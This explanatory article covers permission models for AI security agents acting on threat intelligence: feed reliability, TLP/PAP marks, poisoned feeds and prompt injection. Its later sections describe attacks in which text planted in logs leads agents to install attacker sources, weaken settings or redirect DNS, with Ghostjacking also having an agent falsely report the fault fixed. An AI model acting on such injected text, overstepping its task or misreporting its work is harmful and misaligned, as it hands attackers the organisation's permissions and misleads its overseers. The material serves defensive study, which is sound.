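# Permission models for AI security agents that read threat intelligence and act on it

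## From reading threat reports to acting on them

An AI security agent is a program, built on a large language model, that investigates threats to an organisation's computers and can use tools to respond. For example, it can block an internet address, cut a machine off from the network or disable a user's account. Much of what it reads is threat intelligence, which consists of reports and data about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure. Security companies, governments and victims share this material to help others defend themselves. A permission model is the set of rules for which changes the agent may make, what evidence it needs, and when a person must agree first.

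### The security operations centre

People did this work long before language models existed, and they still do most of it. Large organisations run or hire a security operations centre, or SOC. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), published by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, defines a SOC as a team, mainly of specialists, that works to prevent, detect, analyse, respond to and report on security incidents. The team depends on three kinds of software.

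A SIEM (security information and event management) platform gathers logs from firewalls, servers and applications in one place, compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something does not fit. Such logs and alerts are called telemetry. EDR (endpoint detection and response) runs on individual workstations and servers. Cisco's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* explains that it records what happens on the machine, flags suspicious behaviour and can isolate a machine that an attacker has taken over. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) runs playbooks, which are scripted responses to specific events. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the examples of quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials.

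Automatic action and the errors it causes are therefore not new in this field. In the same guidance, the Centre warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may misclassify ordinary behaviour as an attack, isolate the affected system and disrupt the service that depends on it. The Centre considers SOAR unsuitable for most organisations that lack an experienced security team or a well-established SIEM. It still sees a strong reason to automate, because attackers have automated too and a scripted response can match their speed.

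Most of a SOC's work starts with an alarm of some kind. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, surveyed 444 security staff for the SANS Institute, a training organisation. Endpoint alerts trigger a response for 86% of respondents, SIEM alerts for 78% and complaints from users for 77%. Threat intelligence feeds into the same work: 68% apply it to incident response and 61% to threat hunting, the search for intruders who have set off no alarm. (Only about 150 people completed the part of the survey that covers threat intelligence in depth.)

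### From a published report to a changed network

A hypothetical hospital network has 4,000 workstations and 300 servers. Its security agent receives a security company's report about a criminal group that extorts money from hospitals. The report lists one IP address, one domain name, one file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) and one flaw in a remote-access product (software that lets staff log in from home).

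An analyst or agent handling the report must go through five stages. The first is to extract the specific details from the text. The address, domain and hash are indicators, or technical signs of an attack. The flaw is a weakness that an attack could use, and it matters even if no attacker has targeted the hospital.

The next step is to search the hospital's own records to find out whether any machine has contacted the address or looked up the domain, whether the file exists on any disk, and whether the hospital runs the remote-access product, and in which version. These searches change nothing on the network, but they can take a while. Sasha Slankamenac, an AI architect at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making any judgement. That is a practitioner's estimate rather than a measurement, but it explains why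 people automate this stage so often.

Then somebody has to judge what the matches mean. A workstation that contacted the address may belong to a victim, or to an employee who visited a harmless website on the same rented server. If they judge that an attack is under way, the next stage is containment, which means acting to stop the attack from spreading. The last stage is to record what happened, so that colleagues can check the reasoning and undo the action if it was wrong.

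The hospital's agent could call the following tools.

| Tool | What it does | What a mistaken call costs |
|---|---|---|
| Log search | Finds contact with an address or domain in the SIEM | Time, and possibly exposure of private data |
| Endpoint query | Looks for a file hash on every machine with EDR | Time |
| Inventory lookup | Lists the machines that run a given product and version | Time |
| Firewall block | Stops traffic to and from an IP address | Any legitimate service at that address |
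| Domain block | Stops hospital machines from reaching a domain | A website or cloud service that staff use |
| File quarantine | Locks a file so that it cannot run | A program that somebody needs |
| Machine isolation | Cuts a workstation or server off from the network | One desk, or a service for the whole hospital |
| Account disabling | Ends a user's sessions and refuses new ones | A clinician's access to records |
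| Remote-access shutdown | Closes the way in from outside | Access for on-call doctors and equipment suppliers |
| Ticket or message | Records findings and alerts the staff on duty | Attention |

A wrong action is one that targets something harmless, such as isolating an uninfected machine. Its blast radius is how much damage it could do before someone stops or reverses it. A tool's name reveals little about its blast radius. The machine-isolation tool can disconnect a reception desk computer or the server that holds medication orders, depending on the machine name in the call.

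### What a language model adds to a script

A SOAR playbook could do part of this job. Given the hash in the right format, it could query every endpoint and isolate each machine that has the file. But it could not read the report, so a person would have to extract the hash. Someone would also need to have foreseen the situation and written the steps. According to Slankamenac, generative AI differs because it can read context, combine evidence from several sources and choose between possible actions.

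*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as a loop in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it and reasons over the result before selecting the next. In the hospital, a log search might show that one workstation looked up the domain at 02:14. The agent could then query the EDR system for the program that made the request, find that a word processor had started it, and look for the email that delivered the document. Nobody has to write this sequence in advance, which helps investigations because attackers do not keep to the cases that playbook authors anticipated.

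An agent that uses a language model is less predictable than a playbook. An engineer can read a playbook and know every action it can take and under which conditions. A language model's choice of action depends on all the text it is given, including text the engineer has never seen, and a small change in wording can lead to a different choice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, so that a minor error grows into a major one. It also gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a restart. The agent could do this without exceeding its permissions.

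The agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give it broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this would let the hospital's agent search and report but would rule out nearly everything in the lower half of the table. A hospital that wants faster containment than its night staff can manage has to show that a specific action on specific machines is low-risk, and making that case is a large part of designing a permission model.

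Few organisations seem to have got that far. In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. These figures cover every sort of AI tool, including chatbots that take no action on other systems. The figure for agents alone is much smaller. According to SecurityBrief UK, Splunk's CISO Report 2026 found that 6% of 650 chief information security officers had fully deployed agentic AI in security operations. That figure is rough, because Splunk sells security software and "fully deployed" excludes trials and partial use. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents from January 2023 to March 2026 and concluded that the field has built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

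### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the rule of least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. The rule is meant to limit the damage from accidents and errors as well as from attacks. An agent that only writes summaries for the hospital's analysts needs access to the log search but not to the firewall.

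Least privilege leaves a second problem unsolved. The classic account of it, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own system directory, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

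The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it used its own permission to carry out the user's request. Hardy calls the compiler a "confused deputy" because it drew authority from both the company and the user, and had no way to keep the two apart or to indicate which one it was using for a given write.

Least privilege would have only partly prevented this. If the engineers had limited the compiler to the statistics file, the bills would have survived, but a user could still have named the statistics file and ruined it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user would have had to supply a token for the billing file, which he didn't have.

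A security agent is in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's example. The hospital gives it permission to block addresses, and whoever writes a threat report supplies the addresses. Suppose a report lists the IP address of the outside laboratory that returns the hospital's blood tests. The firewall confirms that the agent may block addresses and cuts off the laboratory. The report needs no hidden command to cause this, just as Hardy's user typed only a file name. Afterwards the logs show a trusted agent taking a permitted action, which the agencies' guidance gives as one reason such misuse can go unnoticed for some time.

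### Authority and autonomy

Giving an agent "more power" can mean giving it more authority or more autonomy. Authority is the set of actions the agent may take, including those that need a person's approval, and autonomy is how far it may use that authority without approval. Two hospitals might give their agents the same authority to isolate servers but different autonomy, with one agent acting immediately and the other preparing the action and waiting for an engineer to confirm it. A third hospital might let its agent only block domains, but do so without asking anybody, which combines narrow authority with high autonomy.

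Microsoft's security researchers made a similar point in June 2026 when they advised "least agency, not just least privilege". They argued that even an agent with minimal permissions can do harm if it has too much autonomy. The two also need different controls: an organisation limits permissions through the accounts and tools it gives the agent, and limits autonomy by requiring approval before the agent's proposals are carried out.

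### The design problem

How much of either should the hospital grant? Suppose the agent has found a match on one machine, and let *p* be the probability that an attacker really controls it. Let *D* be the damage the attacker would do from that machine before a person could respond, and *C* the cost of cutting off a healthy machine for the same period. If the machine is compromised, the person would isolate it anyway, so acting early saves *D* at no extra cost. Acting at once has the better expected result when

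*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*).

With invented figures, *C* = 1 and *D* = 19 for an office workstation would put the probability threshold at 5%, while *C* = 300 and *D* = 100 for the medication server would put it at 75%. No security tool can supply *C*, because it depends on what the hospital does with the machine. Slankamenac therefore wants an organisation's leadership to decide which processes must not be interrupted, and the security staff to configure the controls to match.

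Attackers can interfere with the agent's estimate of *p* because they write some of the emails, log entries, web pages and reports it is based on. They choose the names of their files and domains, and a web server will copy text from a visitor's request into its log. An attacker can use such text to plant false information or for prompt injection, where the model treats text it reads as an instruction. A falsely high estimate could make the hospital disconnect its own server needlessly, and a falsely low one could let the intruder stay.

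Having a person check each action before it happens is the obvious safeguard, but *D* grows while the agent waits for approval. If nobody can look at the medication server until morning and *D* rises from 100 to 300, the threshold for acting alone drops from 75% to 50%. Slow approval therefore strengthens the case for letting the agent act alone, even though fewer people are awake at night to notice a mistake.

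## How much action a piece of intelligence can justify

The hospital's estimate of *p*, the probability that an attacker controls a given machine, usually starts with someone else's claim that an address, domain or file is malicious. Before the agent acts on such a claim, the hospital needs to know who made it, how old it is, what its author allows readers to do with it, and how often similar claims are wrong.

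### Reliability fields in a machine-readable report

Many suppliers publish threat intelligence in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format that stores each indicator as a separate object with named fields. *STIX v2.1* (2025), the specification from the standards body OASIS, defines several fields that bear on reliability. A policy gate can read these fields directly. The gate is ordinary code outside the language model that allows, refuses or escalates each action the agent proposes.

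| Field | Meaning | Possible use in a policy gate |
|---|---|---|
| `created_by_ref` | Who created the object; creators may leave it out to stay anonymous | Look up the hospital's own rating of that source |
| `confidence` | The creator's confidence that the data is correct, from 0 to 100 | Require a minimum value before a block |
| `valid_from`, `valid_until` | The period in which the indicator applies; the end date is optional | Refuse new blocks after the end date and give each block an expiry |
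| `revoked` | Whether the creator has permanently withdrawn the object | Refuse new actions and review old ones |

A missing confidence value means the confidence is unspecified, so a gate should not treat it as zero or as an average. Software can also make the value less precise when importing it. EclecticIQ's commercial platform converts everything from 70 to 100 into "high", according to its documentation, *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*, so a gate that receives only the label cannot distinguish a creator who is fairly sure from one who is certain.

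The larger weakness is that creators score their own indicators, so a careless supplier can put 95 on every one it publishes. Intelligence services have long dealt with this by rating the source and the information separately. The Admiralty Code uses a letter from A to F for the source's record and a number from 1 to 6 for the claim itself. An anonymous tip that other evidence fully confirms would get F1, while a doubtful rumour from a usually reliable company would get B4. The recipient has to supply the letter. EclecticIQ, for instance, has a separate field for source reliability, but it is empty in the documentation's sample of an imported indicator.

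Expiry dates need similar care. Li, Dunn and colleagues, in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, followed 47 feeds of IP addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes from December 2017 to July 2018, and found no clear pattern in how suppliers retire old entries. One feed kept each address for 90 days and another for 30, while a third kept over 99% of its addresses for the whole study. Some feeds list new sightings without marking when they lapse, so the subscriber has to decide. This matters for addresses because they change hands, and one that a criminal used in March may belong to a charity in June. A file's hash changes when its contents do, so a quarantine based on a hash has much less need of an end date.

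Revoking an indicator helps only if the hospital can connect the revocation to actions the agent has already taken. The gate should store the indicator's identifier with every block. When a revoked version arrives, the gate can find the blocks based on that indicator and either lift them or ask an analyst to.

### Who may see it, and what they may do

Suppliers also attach marks that restrict how recipients use a report. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) limits who may see the information. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists five labels in *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*. TLP:RED restricts information to the participants in an exchange, AMBER+STRICT to their organisation, AMBER to the organisation and its clients, and GREEN to a wider community. CLEAR sets no limit. The standard, FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, includes clients under AMBER so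 that they can protect themselves.

These rules also affect where a hospital can run its language model, because sending a report to an outside company's model shares it with that company. *Frequently asked questions*, from France's national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, lets contractors see TLP:AMBER material if they use it only to protect the recipient's systems. It bars them from TLP:RED unless they work embedded in the organisation, a condition a remote model provider would struggle to meet.

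The Permissible Actions Protocol (PAP) covers whether the hospital may block the address, which TLP does not. According to ANSSI, PAP dates from 2016 and first appeared in MISP, a platform for sharing threat data. Kamienski (2022) explains in *STIX 2.1 PAP marking definition* that PAP is needed because some defensive actions alert attackers that they have been noticed, or show them how far the analysis has got. ANSSI interprets the four levels as follows.

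| Use of the information | CLEAR | GREEN | AMBER | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search a copy of a public database that is offline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search the organisation's working systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search public websites and databases | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detect through EDR | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Submit to an online analysis service | Yes | Yes | No | No |
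| Block at a firewall, at a web proxy or through EDR | Yes | Yes | No | No |

TLP and PAP work independently. If the hospital's report carried TLP:GREEN and PAP:AMBER, every hospital in the community could read it and search for the indicators, but none could block them. A gate that checked only TLP would allow the block. ANSSI applies its interpretation only to information it produces, so the hospital should ask other suppliers what they mean by each colour. It should also test that its software keeps the PAP mark, since STIX 2.1 has no built-in PAP label and Kamienski had to define one as an extension.

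### Lookups that reveal an investigation

PAP treats some research as risky because a lookup can alert the attacker. Suppose the criminals have built a file for this hospital alone. If the agent uploads it to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, the criminals can search there for the file's hash. Once the hash appears, they know somebody at the hospital has found the file.

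Visiting the criminals' server can expose the investigation more directly. The server logs the time of the visit and the address it came from, and if the link contains a code unique to one email, the criminals can also tell which employee's mail the hospital is examining. Even looking up a domain name's IP address can send a request to a name server the criminals run.

An attacker who learns this may move to new servers, delete traces or start encrypting files early. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) quotes a director of the security company CrowdStrike who says that attackers detected on one machine have to scrap all their infrastructure. That is expensive, but if the attackers are still inside the network, the hospital has to find them again without the old indicators.

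The hospital's log search, endpoint query and inventory lookup stay within its own systems. Opening a link or querying an outside service reaches beyond them, so the gate should check those calls as it would check a blocking action. This check matters more for an agent than for a fixed playbook, because following a link in a report is an obvious next step for an agent. Where possible, the agent can instead search a local copy of a public database, which ANSSI allows even for PAP:RED information.

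### How good the feeds are

Even a report that permits blocking may list the wrong address. Nobody has a complete list of malicious addresses to check a feed against, so Li and colleagues looked for entries that were plainly wrong or unsafe to block. They checked for addresses that no internet traffic could have reached in the week before the feed listed them, addresses belonging to some 12,000 consistently popular websites, and addresses belonging to five content delivery networks (CDNs), whose servers each carry many unrelated sites.

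Of the 47 address feeds, 33 contained at least one unreachable address, and in 13 feeds these made up more than 1% of the entries. One of the 13, a spam feed, probably included them on purpose. Addresses of popular websites appeared in 21 feeds. One feed listed GitHub, and the malware list of a paid service included Dropbox. CDN addresses made up 3,489 of the 217,073 entries that the same paid list added during the study, or about 1.6%. Automatically blocking a single CDN address can cut off many legitimate services. These counts are a minimum for the error rate, because the method cannot detect a harmless address that belongs to an obscure company.

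The file-hash feeds did better on this test. Less than 1% of the hashes in each feed appeared in a large catalogue of known software, though these included hashes of Microsoft Office programs and the Windows calculator.

Feeds also miss most of what they are meant to record. Li and colleagues compared the feeds that list internet scanners with three months of traffic to a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses, where nearly every visitor is scanning. Together, the feeds contained 1.7% of the roughly 20.7 million scanners seen there. Even among scanners that had probed more than 10,000 addresses in a day, the feeds contained only about 10%. Most of these feeds listed a typical scanner one to three days after it first appeared in that traffic.

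Paying more does not obviously solve this. Bouwman and colleagues obtained the indicators of two leading vendors from 2013 to 2018, in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. They compared the vendors' indicators for 22 attacker groups that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.8% of the IP addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file hashes appeared in both sets. When an indicator appeared in both, one vendor typically listed it more than a month after the other, though that result rests on only 44 indicators.

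Customers seem to mind the gaps less than the false alarms. In 14 interviews with professionals who use paid intelligence, Bouwman and colleagues found that they valued small, selective feeds because these waste less of their analysts' time. The head of one SOC said that a commercial source had negative value for him because most of its alarms were false. An agent can check far more alarms than an analyst, so a hospital might reasonably buy broader and noisier feeds for it, but only to guide searches. Li and colleagues similarly argue that an inaccurate feed with good coverage can suit an investigation, whereas a feed that goes straight into a firewall needs to be accurate and fast.

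These measurements are old, and the figures for any particular feed have surely changed, though Li and colleagues found much the same pattern in data from 2016 and 2018. Jin, Kim and colleagues later studied public STIX data in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* and wrote that empirical research on how well shared intelligence stops attacks was still limited.

### A match at a Vermont utility

An address listed in threat intelligence can be part of a real attack and also a service that ordinary people use. On 29 December 2016 the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published a report on GRIZZLY STEPPE, their name for a hacking campaign by Russian intelligence services. It included a list of indicators for other organisations to check. The Burlington Electric Department, a city-owned utility in Vermont, searched its computers and found a match on one laptop. It isolated the laptop,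 which was not connected to the systems that run the grid, and told federal officials.

The Washington Post then reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid, but soon had to correct the claim. Within days, officials said that an employee had simply checked a Yahoo email account, which connected the laptop to an address on the list.

The utility's own response was reasonable, because isolating one laptop causes little disruption and the search had given it some cause for concern. The serious error was to treat the match as proof of an intrusion. A list of shared infrastructure (addresses that many unrelated people use) could have prompted somebody to check what the laptop was doing before drawing that conclusion. Li and colleagues built such a list for their study, and it included the mail servers of popular websites.

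### Poisoned intelligence

Poisoned intelligence is false information that someone plants in a feed or report to make its readers act wrongly. Burlington was not a case of this, because nobody set out to deceive it. Poisoning works on people and simple scripts as well as on language models.

An attack on the Tor network in 2024 shows how easily someone can provoke false complaints. Tor hides its users' locations by passing their encrypted traffic through servers called relays, mostly run by volunteers. On 20 October, the operators of Tor's central directory servers began receiving complaints that their machines were scanning other networks. As the Tor Project explains in *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the machines had not done any such scanning.

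A computer opens an internet connection by sending a short message, called a SYN packet, which gives a return address. The sender can forge that address. The attacker sent SYN packets to many networks on the port for SSH, a remote-login service, and forged the return addresses to be those of Tor machines. The replies went to Tor machines that had asked for nothing, so no connection was completed and nobody could have tried a password. Yet the complaints described failed logins, according to Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024). The attacker had also picked targets that would complain, including decoy systems and networks that send abuse reports automatically.

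Some hosting companies acted on the complaints by suspending or restricting Tor servers. A few relays went offline for a time, but Tor's users noticed nothing, and investigators had the source shut down on 7 November. The evidence behind a complaint could be very weak. In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, a thread on Tor's mailing list, one operator described a complaint about nine connection attempts over two days.

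Independent evidence could have exposed the forgery. A hosting company could have checked whether the relay had sent any SSH traffic. Another clue, described in CyberInsider's *Tor relays targeted in IP spoofing campaign causing widespread disruptions*, was that relays were receiving replies to messages they had never sent. The networks that complained could have waited for a completed connection before reporting anyone, since a forged return address normally prevents one.

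A second source adds less support if it relies on the same reports as the first. A message to network operators, *A plea to ignore abuse reports from "watchdogcyberdefense.com"*, says that a company behind many of the reports defended them by citing VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many security companies and showed the addresses as infected. If some of those verdicts relied on earlier reports of the same fake scans, they were not independent evidence for the company's claim.

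The hospital is vulnerable to the same attack. If its agent blocks every address a feed lists, an attacker could cut off the blood-test laboratory without contacting the hospital. The attacker would send packets with the laboratory's forged address to a few decoy systems, then wait for a feed to list that address as a scanner. Requiring a high confidence value would not prevent this, because the feed's owner might sincerely believe the sighting.

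The obvious defence is a list of addresses that the agent may not block based on a feed alone. It should cover shared infrastructure, such as CDNs, large email services and Tor relays, as well as the hospital's own suppliers. Criminals use CDNs and cloud services too, so a complete ban on blocking the listed addresses would give them a safe place to operate. A match with the list should therefore send the proposed block to a person or trigger a search for more evidence. The agent may also find a narrower action, such as blocking one domain instead of an address that thousands of sites share.

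### From a match to a probability

In the hospital's case, the report is correct and nobody has poisoned it. The criminals really do use the listed address, but it belongs to a shared hosting company that also serves ordinary websites. Suppose that 5 of the 4,000 workstations are infected and that 4 of those 5 have contacted the address. So have 0.5% of the 3,995 clean workstations, or about 20. The agent's log search returns 24 machines, and the probability that any one of them is infected is

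4 / (4 + 20) ≈ 17%.

The address is a good indicator in the sense that an infected workstation is 160 times as likely to contact it as a clean one (80% against 0.5%), a figure called the likelihood ratio. The probability that a workstation contacting it is infected is still low, because there are about 800 clean workstations for every infected one.

The agent can now look for more evidence on the 24 machines. It might check whether a word processor started the program that contacted the address, which is common when an infected document arrives by email and rare in ordinary browsing. If this is true of half the infected machines on the list and 1% of the clean ones, the likelihood ratio is 50. For a machine where it is true, the odds of infection, which were 4 to 20, become 200 to 20.

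| Evidence about one workstation | Odds, infected to clean | Probability of infection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 to 3,995 | 0.1% |
| Contact with the listed address | 4 to 20 | 17% |
| The same, and a second feed lists the address | 4 to 20 | 17% |
| Contact, and independent evidence with a ratio of 50 | 200 to 20 | 91% |

A second feed adds no evidence if it copied its entry from the first, because both entries then rest on one observation and repeat any mistake in it. Copying is hard to rule out. Bouwman and colleagues found that 83% of the addresses in one free feed also appeared in another, but they had deliberately chosen feeds that others often re-use. Li and colleagues found a feed that shared 93% of its addresses with a larger one, which had published most of them first, but they could not tell whether the smaller feed had copied them or had recorded the same attacks. A gate should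 count original observations, and treat two entries as one unless it can trace them to separate observations.

A second feed based on independent observations of the criminals would make the hospital surer that they use the address. It would not separate the 4 infected workstations from the 20 clean ones, because all 24 contacted the address. The 17% probability is already conditional on the report being right, so a confidence value of 100 would not raise it. To learn more about a workstation, the agent needs evidence from that workstation. An agent that wrongly counted the second feed's listing as another piece of evidence with a ratio of 160 would put the probability at 97% and might isolate the 20 clean workstations.

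These results depend heavily on the inputs. If the criminals had rented a server that nobody else used, perhaps 2 clean workstations would have contacted it, and a match alone would indicate about a 67% probability of infection. If only one workstation in the hospital were infected, with the same 80% chance of contacting the shared address, a match would indicate about a 4% probability, and the endpoint evidence would raise it to 67% instead of 91%.

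The hospital can estimate how often clean machines contact the address by checking its own logs and counting the workstations that did so in the months before the campaign began. The number of infected machines is harder to estimate, because that is what the agent is trying to find out. Past incidents give a rough starting figure, and the agent should report a range when a plausible change in that figure would change the decision. With the invented costs used earlier, even a 17% chance of infection would be enough to isolate an office workstation, although five out of six such isolations would be wrong.

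## How text the agent reads can misuse its permissions

Besides shifting the hospital's estimate of *p*, the text of a report can give the agent its next step through a prompt injection, written as an order or as advice that seems to fit its task. The agent then carries out that step with the hospital's permissions. Unlike poisoned intelligence, prompt injection works only where a language model reads the text and chooses what to do next.

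### How an attacker's words reach the agent

An attacker can put text in front of the hospital's agent without having an account there. Suppose he types a sentence into the username box on the remote-access page. The server refuses the login and writes the attempted username into its log, because investigators need to know which names an intruder tried. The SIEM collects the entry and raises an alert after enough failed logins. The agent then queries the SIEM for the entries behind the alert, and the results include the attacker's sentence. The model chooses its next action with that sentence in its input.

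*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) lists log fields that attackers control, including attempted usernames, web addresses, DNS queries and user agents (the text a browser sends to identify itself). Outsiders also write much of the other material a security agent reads.

| Material | What an outsider can write | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat report or web page | All of it, including text that a browser does not display | When it extracts indicators or follows a link |
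| Web server log | Requested address, user agent, referring page | When it investigates errors or blocked requests |
| Login log | Attempted username | When it investigates failed logins |
| Alert | Any log field that the alert copies | When it opens a case |
| Email | Sender's display name, subject, body, attachments | When staff report a suspicious message |
| Suspicious file | File name, comments, any text inside | When it judges whether the file is malicious |

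### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending the query separately from any value a visitor typed, so that the database never runs the value as part of the query. A language model has no such separate channel. The software around it joins the hospital's instructions, the analyst's question and the result of every tool call into one sequence, and the model computes its next output from all of it. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over text from a tool, but this priority is a learned tendency that unfamiliar wording can defeat.

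The agent's job makes the distinction even harder, because a good threat report gives advice, such as to block a domain or isolate any machine that holds a certain file, and the hospital wants its agent to act on some of that advice. An attacker can write advice in the same style. The two differ in who wrote them and whether they are true, and the agent cannot establish either from the wording. Wilson, in *The Weight of Evidence*, a poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference in 2026, therefore describes the problem as a failure to tell evidence from instructions when attackers write much of the evidence.

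### Harmful actions, suppressed alerts and disclosed data

The most visible result of an injection is a harmful action, such as blocking a supplier or isolating a server. Staff usually notice quickly because something stops working.

A suppressed alert is harder to spot. Wilson, of Microsoft, built a representative alert-sorting agent and altered one piece of evidence in each trial. Changing a single field under the attacker's control could change the agent's verdict, and its written reasoning stayed coherent, so the mistake looked like a sound decision. Wilson recommends making it a higher priority to monitor for silent closures than for noisy escalations. Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, another DEF CON 34 poster, lists two related outcomes: the agent wastes effort on decoy investigations, or text it reads prevents it from reaching any conclusion. Seymour traced attacker-controlled fields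 through a company's working SIEM to the agents that read from it, but the abstract gives no success rates.

An agent can leak data even if none of its tools can change anything. The hospital's agent reads logs, emails and perhaps staff records. If it can also open a web address or query an outside service, an injected passage can lead it to send private data to an outside server as part of the request. Outbound lookups therefore need checking for private data as well as for the risk of alerting an intruder.

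### The "AI Oops" experiments

The most detailed experiments on harmful actions come from a neighbouring field, IT operations. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. Like a security agent, these agents start from an alert, search logs and other telemetry, and then propose or apply a remedy.

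The attacker runs a program that explores the target's public web pages, then sends malformed requests with the attacker's text in every field it can alter. Applications tend to log an error together with the input that caused it, so the attacker's text ends up in the telemetry. On one test application, a social network, 120 requests left 29 records containing the text. The researchers had configured an alert to start the agent when there were more than 100 errors in a minute, and the errors from the attack set it off. The attacker needed no account and no knowledge of the agent.

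The injected text offered a plausible cause for the errors and a matching repair, rather than ordering the agent to do anything unusual. The repair was to add a software source that the attacker controls, downgrade a service to a version with a known flaw, or weaken a security setting. The researchers combined these three repairs with three applications, two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent recommended or carried out the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. A third model judged whether the agent's remedy matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

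The attack succeeded in 97% of trials on the social network and 82% on a hotel-booking application. The hotel application recorded only web addresses from the attacker, and encoding garbled the text in them. The attack succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 (84%) than against GPT-4o (96%). Both models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of the exact rate for a current model.

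Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on how the attacker words the text. The researchers also tried ten well-known kinds of injection, such as telling the model to disregard its instructions, on the combination that had been easiest to attack. All of them failed, and the agent recognised just over half of the attempts as malicious. A hospital that tested its agent only with such crude orders might wrongly conclude that it was safe. Testing without the real model is also unreliable. *Poisoning the Watchtower* compares real models with a rule-based stand-in for an analyst, and the stand-in mispredicted the models' behaviour substantially, especially for direct orders.

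Pasquini and colleagues noticed that the agents often made the attacker's false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up and added the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied. A person asked to approve that repair would see an explanation with correct details from the organisation's own systems.

The researchers expect the attack to transfer easily to security operations, but they did not test it there. A security agent may have instructions to expect hostile text, which could lower the attack's success rate.

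### Removing the attacker's words from the logs

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it. Before deployment, the defender runs the attack program with a harmless, unique string in place of the attacker's text, then searches the telemetry for that string to find which fields outsiders can write. A language model drafts a pattern for each kind of entry, and ordinary code uses the patterns to replace the risky values with labels while the system runs. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user failed to log in forty times, but not what name that user typed. People can still read the original log.

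When the researchers repeated their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded. They also tested whether the defence made the agent worse at its ordinary work by giving the agent 12 fault-handling tasks, three times each. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 of 36 without it. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the agent never solved five of the tasks with or without the defence, and a test this small could miss a moderate loss in performance.

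The defence fails if the set-up misses a field or a log entry has no regular structure to match, and it does not protect inputs other than telemetry. It also relies on text from users rarely helping anyone repair a fault, but in a security investigation the attacker's text is often the evidence. A strange web address may show which flaw an intruder tried to exploit, and an attempted username shows which account he wanted. The hospital could mask some log fields, but an outsider wrote the whole threat report, so masking all the outside text would leave nothing to analyse.

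### Ghostjacking

On 9 August 2026, researchers from the start-up Tenet Security demonstrated a similar attack, which they called Ghostjacking, at DEF CON. Tenet, which launched publicly in June (SiliconANGLE, 2026), sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

Their main example used Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic to websites. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's firewall is certain to block. The request's user-agent field contains text disguised as a security scanner's report of a fault in the site's DNS settings, which direct visitors and email to the right servers. The firewall blocks the request and logs the field. Later, somebody asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests. The agent reads the false report and changes the DNS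 settings to fix the supposed fault, which sends the site's traffic and email to the attacker. It then reports the issue as resolved.

The agent in the demonstration was Cursor, a coding tool that had permission both to read Cloudflare's records and to change Cloudflare's settings. The firewall worked as intended, and the attacker never had a password.

Tenet says the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against another agent, Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6. This is a vendor's laboratory result for one agent in one configuration. If "nine times out of ten" means nine successes in ten trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) claims that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to be based on how many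 of them use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog (48%), a monitoring service that Tenet also attacked. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare set-up, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

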